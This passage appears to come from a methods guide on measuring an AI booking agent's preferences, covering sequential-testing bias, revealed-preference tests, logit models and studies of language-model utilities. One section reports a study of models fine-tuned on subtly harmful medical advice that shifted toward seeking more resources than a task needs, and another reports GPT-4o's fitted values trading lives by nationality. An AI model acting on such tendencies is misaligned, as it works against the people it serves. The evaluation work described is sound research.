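When choices are noisy, saving questions this way can bias estimates and invalidate ordinary standard errors, which assume that the auditor fixed the questions and their number in advance. Suppose the agent accepts a $30 pair in exactly half of all runs. The auditor asks once, moves on if the agent declines, and asks a second time if it accepts. The recorded acceptance rate is then 0% half of the time, 50% a quarter of the time and 100% a quarter of the time, so it averages 37.5%, although the true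 rate is 50%.

A similar problem arises if the auditor recomputes the 95% interval after every answer and stops as soon as it excludes the principal's $40. Given enough questions, even an agent whose *v* is exactly $40 would fail.

The simplest remedy is sample splitting, though it wastes some data. The auditor uses the adaptive questions only to find the right price range, then estimates *v* from a fresh batch of questions fixed in advance.

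Inverse-probability weighting lets the auditor use all of the answers. The auditor picks each question at random with known probabilities, which can depend on earlier answers, and weights each answer by one over its question's probability. An answer to a question that had a 10% chance of being picked counts five times as much as an answer to one that had a 50% chance. Very small probabilities make the estimate erratic, so in practice the auditor has to keep every question reasonably likely.

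For the stopping problem, statisticians use confidence sequences, which are intervals wide enough to remain valid however often the auditor checks the results. Another option is a Bayesian analysis, which updates beliefs about *v* the same way whether or not earlier answers determined the next question, but its accuracy depends on how good the assumed choice model and starting beliefs are.

None of these corrections helps if the questions change the agent's behaviour. The auditor should therefore ask each question in a new conversation, so that the agent cannot adjust to the earlier ones.

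### Testing the experiment itself

A principal who finds no difference between two versions of an agent needs to know whether the experiment could have found one. Kaplan addressed this by checking how well a test could detect whether further training had changed a model's tendencies, such as seeking more resources than a task needs. The main test had 30 questions about self-interest, each worded six ways, and a separate language model classified the answers.

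Kaplan's first check was a null test comparing two independent sets of answers from the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 versions and settings, the measured difference averaged 0.6 percentage points and was typically about 3 points in either direction. The 95% interval excluded zero in two of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

In the second check, Kaplan fine-tuned models on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. The smallest shift that the test would detect 80% of the time is 2.8 standard errors. In these results, that was about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering, and between 6.5 and 11 points for the same model without reasoning and for Llama 3.1 8B. Halving any of these figures would take four times as many questions.

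Qwen's results depended heavily on whether it reasoned first. The table shows the change in its rate of acceptable answers on self-interest, in percentage points, compared with a version trained only on correct advice:

| Harmful share of training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

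At a harmful share of 75%, the test with reasoning on detected no shift, and it was precise enough to rule out one of more than about 3 points. With reasoning off, the same weights showed a shift of 30 points. Allowing even 256 tokens of reasoning reduced the measured shift by about four-fifths.

Kaplan offers several explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also restore the effect of the original safety training. The experiment does not show which explanation is right, and it covers only two small models with deliberately harmful training. It still shows that a precise null result in one setting may not hold in another.

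Both checks are easy to adapt to a booking agent. For a null test, the principal estimates *v* twice from separate runs of the same agent. For a known dose, the principal tells the agent that the traveller values an hour at $60 and checks whether the experiment recovers that value. An estimate of $45 would mean either that the method underestimates *v* or that the agent follows the instruction only partly.

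### Settings and versions as part of the sample

Survey statisticians draw a sample from a list of cases called the sampling frame. For an AI agent that books flights, the frame has to cover the model version, reasoning setting, temperature, instructions and tools, as well as the flights. If a company shortens the agent's reasoning to save money, a test with full reasoning describes an agent that the company does not use. Kaplan also cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

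Leaving settings out of the sample makes standard errors too small. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) studied evaluations in which one language model grades another. In two applications, on safety and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for the choice of grader and prompt wording, so the correct intervals would be two to three times as wide.

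In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on pairs of answers, adding more comparisons made 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt less likely to contain the true value. With 2,000 comparisons, they contained it only 78% of the time, because they had narrowed around the result for that particular grader and prompt.

This problem should be smaller in a flight experiment, because the booking is itself the answer and no model has to grade it. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test with an answer key, Messing found that the usual intervals contained the true value at least 91% of the time. The software around the model can still matter. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents on computer tasks, the published intervals separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models, but none after Messing allowed for differences between the sets of tools and instructions that the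 agents ran with. A principal who can ask 1,000 questions would probably learn more by spreading them over the four or five configurations that the agent will run in than by asking them all in one.

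## Testing whether the choices reveal a stable preference

Estimating *v* makes sense only if the agent's choices reflect a single *v*. Suppose the agent pays $50 to save an hour on one trip but refuses to pay $30 to save an hour on an otherwise identical trip. No fixed value of an hour is consistent with both choices, but a fitting routine would still return an estimate.

Whether an agent has a stable preference depends on whether its choices are consistent with one another, whether they stay the same when the wording changes, and whether the same preference governs what it does in other situations. Language models have often done well on consistency and badly on the other two.

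### A forbidden cycle

Economists have a test of consistency that does not assume an hour has a fixed dollar value, or any other particular form of preference. Suppose a company lets its booking agent spend points on two extras for each group trip, legroom upgrades and lounge passes. The agent makes these purchases:

| Trip | Prices (upgrade, pass) | Agent buys (upgrades, passes) | Cost | Cost of the other trip's bundle |
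|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 2) | (1, 2) | 5 | 4 |
| Second | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 5 | 4 |

On each trip, the agent could have bought the other bundle and had a point left over. If it always prefers more extras to fewer, the first purchase implies that it prefers (1, 2) to (2, 1), and the second implies the opposite.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that span several purchases. Buying bundle x at prices p, for a total cost of p·x, reveals a preference for x over any bundle y that would have cost no more, and a strict preference if y would have cost less. These preferences form chains, so if x is preferred to y and y to z, then x is preferred to z. The choices satisfy GARP if no chain that includes a strict preference leads back to its starting point. According to *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019),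 the condition comes from the economist Sydney Afriat and its name from Hal Varian.

Afriat's theorem says that a finite set of budget choices fits some well-behaved utility function exactly when the choices satisfy GARP. "Well-behaved" means continuous, concave and higher for bundles that contain more. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, gives an equivalent condition that a computer can check. There must be a number u and a positive number λ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

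u_s − u_t ≤ λ_t × (p_t·x_s − p_t·x_t).

Here u_t is the utility of the bundle bought on trip t, and λ_t is the value of an extra point on that trip. In the example, the other bundle always costs one point less, so the condition requires u₂ − u₁ ≤ −λ₁ and u₁ − u₂ ≤ −λ₂. Adding the two gives 0 ≤ −(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. When suitable numbers exist, they also define a utility function. The utility of any bundle x is the smallest value of u_t + λ_t × (p_t·x − p_t·x_t) across the purchases, and every observed purchase maximises it.

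The theorem assumes a fixed price for each good. *Unifying Revealed Preference and Revealed Rational Inattention* (2021) describes Forges and Minelli's extension of it to budgets where prices change with quantity, as when a second checked bag costs more than the first.

If the agent passes, no further test of the same choices could show that it lacks a consistent preference. But many utility functions may fit those choices, and none of them has to involve a constant *v*. An agent that would pay $60 for the first hour saved and $10 for each hour after that could satisfy GARP.

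### The efficiency index

A single mistake can violate the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), so economists usually report how serious the violations are. The most common measure is Afriat's critical cost efficiency index (CCEI). It counts a purchase as evidence that the agent prefers what it bought to another bundle only if that bundle would have cost at most a fraction *e* of what the agent spent. The index is the largest *e* at which the choices satisfy GARP.

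In the example, each alternative cost 4 points out of 5, or 80%. At any *e* above 0.8, both comparisons count and contradict each other. At exactly 0.8, each alternative costs the whole reduced budget, so neither preference is strict and the contradiction disappears. The index is therefore 0.8, which loosely means that the agent behaves like a consistent chooser that wastes up to 20% of its budget.

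The money pump index instead measures how much a trader could extract from the agent. The trader buys (2, 1) for 4 points at the first trip's prices and sells it to the agent for 5 at the second trip's prices, then buys (1, 2) for 4 at the second trip's prices and sells it to the agent for 5 at the first trip's. The trader's profit is 2 of the 10 points the agent spends, again 20%.

Andrews points out a flaw in each measure. The CCEI can equal 1 even when GARP fails if two bundles cost exactly the same. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range prevents such ties. The money pump index is positive exactly when GARP fails, but a tiny change in the choices can make it jump.

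The CCEI also depends only on the worst contradiction, so a single misread price among 25 purchases could produce a score of 0.8. The Houtman–Maks index, the largest number of choices that are consistent with one another, helps distinguish one serious mistake from widespread inconsistency.

### Whether a random chooser would pass

A high score means little if almost any chooser would get one. Suppose an agent spends its points at random, with fractions of an extra allowed and every bundle on the budget line equally likely. In the two-trip example, it contradicts itself only if its bundle for the first trip is in the third of the line with the fewest upgrades and its bundle for the second trip is in the third with the fewest passes. This has a 1/9 chance, so a random chooser passes the test 89% of the time. If the second trip's budget were 9 points instead of 5, the two budget lines would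 barely cross and a random chooser would pass the test 97% of the time, and if one budget lay entirely inside the other, every chooser would pass.

A standard check, which the economist Stephen Bronars proposed in 1987, is to simulate random choosers on the planned budgets and count how many violate GARP. Adding budgets that cross near the middle raises that count.

However, some non-random agents also pass without weighing the options against each other. An agent that always splits its points equally between the two extras, whatever they are, satisfies GARP on any set of budgets. So does one that always spends all its points on lounge passes.

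A demanding test has the opposite problem, in that most people fail it. *GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) examined the choices of 154 people who had each faced 50 budgets with three goods. Only 20 of them satisfied GARP, and the average CCEI was 0.870. The paper also cites evidence that the CCEI is very sensitive to experimental design, so a score of 0.95 on one set of budgets may be less impressive than 0.90 on another. A principal can interpret an agent's score better by comparing it with the scores of simulated choosers on the same budgets, some random and some with a fixed preference and a little noise.

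### GPT-3.5 and the wording of prices

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, were the first to give a GPT model this test. They asked GPT-3.5 to divide 100 points between two goods at 25 different sets of prices, repeated this 100 times for each of four kinds of choice, and gave 347 Americans similar tasks. The budgets were demanding enough that 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

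The table shows the average CCEI. The last two columns show the average after Chen and colleagues changed the format. In one variation, they gave prices as "Y points = 1 unit" instead of "1 point = X units", which left the budgets unchanged. In the other, they offered 11 bundles from each budget line instead of a free choice.

| Points divided between | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, 11 options |
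|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for another | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

In the original format, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people. Changing the format made both less consistent, but it affected GPT-3.5 more. When Chen and colleagues reworded the prices in the choice between oneself and another person, the model even tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive.

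Another doubt is that GPT-3.5 may have been applying one rule for dividing points, whatever the points would buy. Chen and colleagues estimated how much weight a chooser puts on the first of the two goods. Among people, the weight was 0.74 for their own payment and 0.58 for meat. For GPT-3.5, all four weights fell between 0.50 and 0.51, and its willingness to substitute one good for the other was nearly the same in all four cases. Choices made by such a rule would satisfy GARP but reveal little about how the model values money against time.

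GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, and later work has looked at other ways of making a model's choices less consistent. Chen and colleagues found that telling the model to act as a person of a given age, sex, education or ethnicity made no difference to its scores. But Andrews reports that Wen (2025) found much lower GARP compliance when prompts assigned professional roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert".

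*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) applies a stricter test than GARP. It tests whether the numbers a language model gives when judging offers could come from one stable utility, in which an offer is worth the item's value minus its price. The paper finds that they could not, which matters here because a dollar value of time requires a utility of this kind.

### Training a model to pass

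Andrews proposes using violations both to evaluate models and to train them. A developer would generate budget problems, collect the model's choices, compute 1 − CCEI and use the result as a penalty in training. The penalty depends only on whether the model's choices are consistent with each other, so no one has to supply correct answers. Andrews recommends keeping the model's role fixed within each batch and describing the same problem in several ways, so that changing a choice when the wording changes also counts as a violation.

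Similar theorems cover beliefs. Stated probabilities are coherent exactly when no combination of bets at those odds guarantees a loss. Another condition can be used to test whether portfolio choices fit a single set of beliefs and a single utility function. Andrews found no published test of that joint condition on a language model.

Aguiar and Kashaev fine-tuned Chronos-2, Amazon's forecasting model, on the purchases of simulated shoppers who satisfied GARP, rather than penalising violations of it. This reduced the model's error in predicting real people's choices by 31% one period ahead and by 17–18% over longer horizons, even though most of those people violated GARP. The result does not show whether a model's own choices are consistent.

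Consistent choices across many well-crossed budgets are some evidence that one preference lies behind them, but this evidence is weaker if a developer has trained the model to pass the test, because the training is enough to explain the consistency. The model might have learned to divide points evenly in budget problems but still choose flights as erratically as before. If the consistency does carry over to flights, it is useful whatever its source, because it makes the agent's bookings easier to predict. The principal can check whether it carries over by testing the agent in a format the developer did not train on, such as full flight searches.

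The penalty also does not favour the principal's values. It is zero for a consistent agent whether that agent values an hour at $15 or $40, and, as Andrews stresses, a perfectly coherent model could have terrible aims. Training might also shift *v*, so the principal would need to estimate it again.

### Coherent rankings and their critics

Budget problems cover only goods with prices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested for consistent preferences over 500 states of the world, from "You receive a pet parrot" to AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes in both orders and asked which they preferred. They then fitted a random utility model in which each outcome's utility follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is

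Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)),

where Φ converts the standardised gap into a probability.

For choices between pairs, the counterpart of a GARP violation is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Choosing by coin flip would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples. In the largest models, the rate was below 1%, and the fitted utilities predicted choices better than they did in smaller models. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems had emerged in the models. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

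*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) challenges that finding by changing the answer format. GPT-4o favoured some countries when it had to choose which of two people from different countries to save, using a four-point scale with no neutral answer. When a five-point scale included "No preference", it chose that answer for every pair.

This shows that the forced choices do not reveal a ranking that GPT-4o expresses in every format. The model may not be truly indifferent, though, since developers may have trained it to say that all lives are equal. The experiment also compared one life with one life, so it did not directly test the ten-to-one exchange rate. The forced choice is the more relevant format for a booking agent, which has to buy one of the flights.

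Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made outcomes slightly better or worse. If an agent prefers flight A to flight C, it should still prefer A after a $50 price cut. The researchers took 100 statements from Mazeika and colleagues and wrote seven versions of each, from least to most attractive. They asked models to choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times per pair. A model passed for a given comparison statement if it chose each better version at least as often as any worse one.

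Across 16 models and settings, the average pass rate was 59.5%. But when the models compared two versions of the same statement directly, they picked the better one 97% of the time. The version they saw also predicted their choices against other statements quite well.

These results are compatible with the low rate of cycles in Mazeika and colleagues' experiment. Three outcomes drawn at random from 500 are often far apart, so a cycle requires a large mistake. Neighbouring versions of one statement are close together, and each set of seven can fail at any of six steps. If reversals were independent, a rate of about 8% per step would produce a pass rate of 60%. Similarly, in the flight example, a fitted *v* might predict most bookings well but be unreliable when two flights are nearly tied.

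Ajayi and colleagues found no clear benefit from larger models, but some from reasoning before answering:

| Model | Pass rate, reasoning off | Pass rate, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25% | 58% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76% | 80% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 72% | 74% |
| GLM-4.5 | 80% | 71% |

A model whose choices did not respond to the improvements would still pass every time, because its rate of choosing each version would never fall. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest pass rate, but its choices changed unusually little from one version to the next. Reasoning reduced the share of comparisons with a statistically clear upward trend in all three GPT-5.4 models, so some of the apparent gain in coherence may be a loss of sensitivity to the improvements. A principal who runs the price-cut test should check both that the agent's choices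 eventually change and that they never change in the wrong direction.

### Whether the preferences govern other behaviour

Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with their highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is some evidence that the utilities apply beyond choices between "A" and "B", although naming a favourite is still close to the original task.

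Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tried a more distant test. They fitted utilities for seven language models over outcomes such as saving the lives of people of a given nationality or religion, saving animals, and adopting particular policies. The utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations from Chinese, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won a competition. The outcome was among the model's favourites in one version of each prompt and near the bottom of its ranking in the other. Three language models judged each pair of texts without seeing the promised outcomes.

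Zhou and Ackerman used the same procedure to test other changes to the prompt:

| Text expected to win or lose | Comparison text | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome promised | Dispreferred outcome promised | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Direct request for strong effort | No such request | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" at the task | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
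| Harmful outcome promised | No outcome promised | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The null result in the first row is informative because the other rows show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. The models had room to improve on the ordinary prompt, since asking for effort easily beat it, but promising a preferred outcome did no better than that prompt. Larger gaps in utility did not produce larger effects, and letting the models reason did not help on the essays. Any benefit from promising a preferred outcome is therefore probably small on average across these tasks.

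Other explanations are possible. The models may not have believed that a sponsor would pay. They did respond to harmful outcomes, so they had not simply ignored the promises. But developers train models to avoid assisting with harm, so that response could be a habit triggered by the text. A request for effort is also an instruction, so its success shows that the models follow instructions, without showing that an incentive could motivate them.

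The post *do llms have desires* explains that the researchers also selected the tasks. They chose writing tasks on which asking for effort improved quality, after finding that it did not raise scores on three standard tests of science, mathematics and coding. This made the experiment more sensitive but left other kinds of work untested. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models of the time either.

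Zhou and Ackerman suggest that apparently misaligned preferences are therefore "not necessarily a safety concern", but this offers limited reassurance for delegated decisions. A booking agent that values an hour at $15 can harm its principal by choosing the wrong flights, even if it doesn't try harder for outcomes it ranks highly. Zhou and Ackerman also describe a study by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' preferences predicted their advice on donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. Preferences may therefore carry over to other choices without affecting effort.

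The principal needs to know whether *v* carries over from simple menus to real bookings. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) expresses the options in many different choice tests in terms of one utility function and compares the resulting preferences with those inferred from strategic interactions. A principal could similarly estimate *v* from two-flight menus, use it to predict what the agent will buy in full searches, and compare the prediction errors with those on new menus. If the menus imply $40 an hour and the searches imply $15, the search estimate is the better guide to how the agent will spend the principal's money.

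## Fitting a choice model and comparing principal and agent

An agent whose choices are noisy may pay $50 to save an hour on one trip and refuse to pay $30 on the next, yet still have a stable preference. A choice model allows for this by giving each choice a probability, so an unlikely choice counts against a value of *v* without ruling it out.

### From random utility to a probability

In a random utility model, the utility of each flight has two parts:

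U = V + ε.

V is the systematic part, which depends on the features the analyst records. The noise, ε, stands for everything else that affects the choice. For a booking agent, V might be

V = −0.02 × price − 0.40 × hours.

The usual assumption is that each option gets an independent draw of noise from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve for which the chance of a draw below x is exp(−e^(−x)). This assumption is attractive mainly because it leads to a simple formula, which Buchanan and Foster derive in three steps.

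1. Suppose flight A's noise happens to equal x. A beats a rival flight j if j's noise is below V_A − V_j + x. The chance of that is exp(−e^(−x) × e^(V_j − V_A)).
2. The draws are independent, so the chance that A beats every rival is the product of these terms. Multiplying by the density of x gives e^(−x) × exp(−K × e^(−x)), where K is the sum of e^(V_j − V_A) over all the flights, including A.
3. To cover every possible x, integrate this expression. Substituting t = e^(−x) turns it into the integral of e^(−Kt) from zero to infinity, which is 1/K.

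The probability of choosing A is therefore

P(A) = e^(V_A) ÷ (sum of e^(V_j) over all the flights).

This is the logit model. With two flights it simplifies to

P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B))).

The S-shaped curve used earlier to plan the flight experiment was this formula with a coefficient of −0.10 per dollar.

### The flight example

Suppose the analyst has fitted the model to both the agent's and the principal's choices, and a new trip offers a slow flight that is $100 cheaper than the fast one but takes 3.5 hours longer.

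| | Agent | Principal |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient per dollar | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| Coefficient per hour | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Value of an hour | $20 | $40 |
| V of slow flight minus V of fast flight | 2.0 − 1.4 = 0.6 | 1.0 − 1.4 = −0.4 |
| Chance of taking the slow flight | 65% | 40% |

The value of an hour is the hour coefficient divided by the dollar coefficient. The principal values 3.5 hours at $140, so booking the slow flight saves $100 but takes extra time worth $140, for a net loss of $40. The agent's average loss on trips like this is 65% of $40, or about $26.

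The principal's own 40% is harder to interpret. If the noise is all mistakes, the principal would lose about $16 per trip when booking without the agent, and delegation adds only $10 to that loss. But the noise may also include things the principal cares about that the analyst did not record, such as a late departure. Some of the principal's slow bookings would then be correct, and the $40 would overstate their cost.

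### How the fitting works

Analysts usually find the coefficients by maximum likelihood. For any trial pair of coefficients, the logit formula gives the probability of each choice the agent made. The product of these probabilities is the likelihood, and a computer searches for the coefficients that maximize it. For example, if the agent took the slow flight on 65 of 100 runs, that result is about 300,000 times more probable under the agent's coefficients in the table than under the principal's.

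However, many other coefficients fit those 100 runs just as well, because a rate of 65% implies only that the difference in V is about 0.6. An agent with coefficients of −0.006 per dollar and zero per hour would choose the slow flight equally often, although it puts no value on time. To separate the two coefficients, the analyst needs at least one more kind of pair, with a different break-even rate.

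### Why raw coefficients mislead

Even unlimited choices cannot reveal everything about utility. Adding 5 to the utility of every flight leaves the choices unchanged, because only differences in utility affect them. Multiplying both the systematic utilities and the noise by ten also leaves them unchanged. The choices therefore identify only utility differences divided by the size of the noise. Software normalises the model by giving the noise a standard size. Transport and Mobility Laboratory's *Multinomial logit*, a set of lecture slides, warns that "not identifiable" does not mean "not existing". The noise still has a size, but its effect is hidden in the coefficients.

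In the flight example, suppose that V is simply minus the full cost in dollars, as each chooser sees it. Then

coefficient per dollar = −scale, and coefficient per hour = −scale × *v*,

where the scale is larger when the noise is smaller. The agent's scale is 0.02 and the principal's is 0.01, so the principal's choices contain twice as much noise in dollar terms.

In the table, the agent and the principal have the same hour coefficient, −0.40, but the principal values an hour twice as much. An analyst who compared only the hour coefficients would wrongly conclude that they care equally about time. The analyst could just as easily make the opposite mistake with an agent whose coefficients were −0.02 and −0.80. That agent would look twice as sensitive to everything as the principal but would have the same *v* of $40.

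According to Hess and Train (2017), such differences in scale arise because people whose choices depend heavily on factors outside the model have small coefficients on the factors inside it. An AI agent that often picks the first flight listed will have small coefficients if the analyst leaves list position out of the model, and larger ones if the analyst includes it.

Dividing one coefficient by another removes the scale, so the dollar value of an hour can be compared across choosers. But the ratio becomes unstable when the price coefficient is close to zero. If the principal's price coefficient were −0.010 with a standard error of 0.004, its 95% interval would run from about −0.018 to −0.002. Even if the hour coefficient were known exactly, the value of an hour could then be anywhere from $22 to $185.

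Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a formal test in 1993. The analyst fits a separate model to each chooser, then fits a joint model in which the agent's coefficients must equal the principal's multiplied by a single number, which the model estimates. If the joint model fits almost as well as the separate ones, a difference in noise is enough to explain the difference in coefficients. If it fits much worse, the two choosers make different trade-offs. With enough data, the flight example would fail this test, since no single number multiplies −0.01 and −0.40 to give −0.02 and −0.40.

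### Legislators and voters

The ratio works because a dollar and an hour are the same for the principal and the agent. Political scientists face a harder version of the problem when they ask whether legislators' views are close to those of their voters, because ideology has no natural unit. A popular solution is to ask voters how they would have voted on bills that legislators actually voted on, then fit a single model to both groups:

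probability of voting yes = Φ(β × position − α).

Here, position is where a person stands on a left–right scale, Φ converts the result into a probability, and each bill has its own α and β. In a preliminary draft, *Has Joint Scaling Solved the Achen Objection to Miller and Stokes?*, Lewis and Tausanovitch (2013) point out that the model puts legislators and voters on one scale only if each bill's α and β are the same for both groups.

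One shared bill cannot test that assumption, because shifting and stretching one group's scale can absorb any difference. With several shared bills, the same shift and stretch must work for all of them, and it did not in either dataset that Lewis and Tausanovitch examined. In the first, the model correctly predicted 81% of senators' votes on the shared bills when it used common values of α and β, and 88% when each group had its own. In the second, the figures for legislators were 82% and 88%. Overall accuracy in the first dataset barely changed, from 83.1% to 83.3%, so an analyst who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the problem.

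Their explanation is that the two groups were effectively answering different questions. A voter in a survey judges quickly from a one- or two-line description, whereas a senator has staff and knows which interests are at stake.

A traveller and an AI agent can differ in the same way. The agent may read every baggage fee on the page while the traveller notices only the headline fare, so "price" means something different for each. A difference in *v* could then reflect what they read as much as what they value. Giving both the same pairs in the same words reduces this risk. The analyst can also estimate separate coefficients for fares and fees, since someone who considers both should give a dollar of either about the same weight.

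### An agent that never errs

Maximum likelihood fails when the agent is perfectly consistent. Suppose saving one hour costs $20, $30, $50 and $60 in four different pairs. The agent pays $20 and $30 and refuses the other two prices, however often the analyst asks. The table shows how well three sets of coefficients, all with a *v* of $40, fit one round of these choices.

| Coefficient per dollar | Coefficient per hour | Likelihood of the four choices |
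|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −4 | 0.41 |
| −0.2 | −8 | 0.75 |
| −0.4 | −16 | 0.96 |

Doubling the coefficients always improves the fit, so no finite coefficients maximize the likelihood, which approaches 1 without reaching it. Statisticians call this perfect separation. In practice, the software stops at large estimates that depend on its settings, usually with very large standard errors.

The data don't determine the ratio either, because any *v* strictly between $30 and $50 can bring the likelihood arbitrarily close to 1 if the coefficients are large enough. They support only bounds, as in the first flight examples, so the analyst should report that *v* is between $30 and $50. Some analysts instead add a penalty for large coefficients. This makes the coefficient estimates finite, but where the estimate of *v* falls between the bounds depends partly on the penalty.

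Perfect separation is a particular risk with AI agents because developers and testers often set the temperature to zero. At that setting, repeating the same four questions ten thousand times would add no information.

### What shopping agents will pay for

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) fitted a logit model to the choices of AI shopping agents. Its simulator, ACES, shows an agent a page from a mock online shop, with eight products in two rows of four. The researchers told the agent to pick something suitable for a typical person, so the choices reflect the agent's defaults. They generated 500 pages for each of eight product categories, shuffling the products' positions at random, changing prices, ratings and numbers of reviews, and assigning badges such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick".

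Their model includes a separate constant for each product, which accounts for lasting differences in appeal. The table gives some of the other coefficients for three models from 2025. The position coefficients are relative to the bottom row or the fourth column of the page.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.34 |
| First column | −0.30 | 1.12 | −0.26 |
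| Second column | 0.56 | 0.02 | −0.74 |
| Third column | 0.42 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| Logarithm of price | −1.62 | −1.61 | −2.19 |
| One extra star of rating | 4.91 | 8.30 | 5.39 |

These coefficients imply that if all eight products were identical, GPT-4.1 would choose the one in the top left corner 37% of the time, three times the rate expected by chance. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose the second product in the top row 27% of the time and the one in the bottom right corner less than 5%.

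Cherep and colleagues' shopping experiment measured effects in percentage points, which mix preference with consistency. Allouah and colleagues also divided by the price coefficient, which shows how much more a seller could charge for a product with some advantage without making the agent less likely to buy it:

| Advantage | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row instead of bottom row | 113% | 91% | 17% |
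| "Overall Pick" badge | 92% | 65% | 138% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 stars | 35% | 67% | 28% |
| Twice as many reviews | 19% | 37% | 17% |

Comparing the ratios instead of the coefficients reverses the order of two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash has a larger rating coefficient than Claude Sonnet 4 (5.39 against 4.91), but it would pay less for a better rating because it is also more sensitive to price.

Instructions also changed the trade-offs. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to ignore position and prioritise price, its price coefficient went from −1.74 to −5.64 and its rating coefficient fell from 4.89 to 2.07. The extra amount it would pay for another 0.1 stars therefore dropped from about 32% to about 4%. If the instruction had only made its choices less noisy, it would have scaled up both coefficients by the same factor. Telling it only to ignore position made no significant difference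 to its position coefficients.

The estimates also depend on the model version. While Allouah and colleagues were writing, Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The top-row coefficient went from −0.07 to 0.59, and one fitness watch lost about 25 percentage points of market share, though the products were the same. A change in noise could not have reversed the coefficient's sign, because noise only rescales coefficients by a positive factor. When the researchers repeated the main experiment about seven weeks later, the results for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 were nearly the same, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's preference for the top row had grown, even though the model's name had not changed.

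A fitted model can also predict poorly on menus unlike those it was fitted to. In a separate test, the agents saw listings that were identical except that one had a rating 0.1 stars higher. GPT-4.1's coefficients imply that it would choose the higher-rated listing out of eight about a quarter of the time, but it did so about 85% of the time. A likely reason is that the noise in the main experiment includes differences between products that the coefficients miss, and identical listings have no such differences. A logit model fitted to varied itineraries could similarly underestimate how reliably a booking agent picks the cheaper of two nearly identical flights.

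### Reading utilities from a model's scores

For some AI agents, the analyst can observe more than the choices. Before a language model produces a token, it computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. It then picks a token at random with probability

e^(score ÷ temperature) ÷ (sum of e^(score ÷ temperature) over all tokens).

Buchanan and Foster point out that this is exactly the logit choice formula, with the score as systematic utility and the temperature as the size of the noise. If a model must answer "A" or "B" in a single token, the gap between the two scores is a utility difference, which an economist studying people would have to estimate. The gap can still be measured when the model would choose "A" 99.99% of the time, so perfect separation is not a problem.

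The equivalence follows from arithmetic, so it does not show that a model has preferences about the options. It would hold equally for a model that always favoured the letter A. Buchanan and Foster therefore also tested whether the scores behaved like stable utilities.

They asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return between 2% and 18% and a standard deviation between 10% and 55%. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results to remove any fixed advantage of coming first. For the seven models with public weights they read the scores directly. For the other five they asked each question about 20 times and used maximum likelihood. The assumed utility was

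V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return and σ the standard deviation, both in percent. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. They also estimated κ, the scale, which converts a one-point difference in V into a difference in scores.

| Model | Risk aversion β | Scale κ | Stability when a third option appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.003 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
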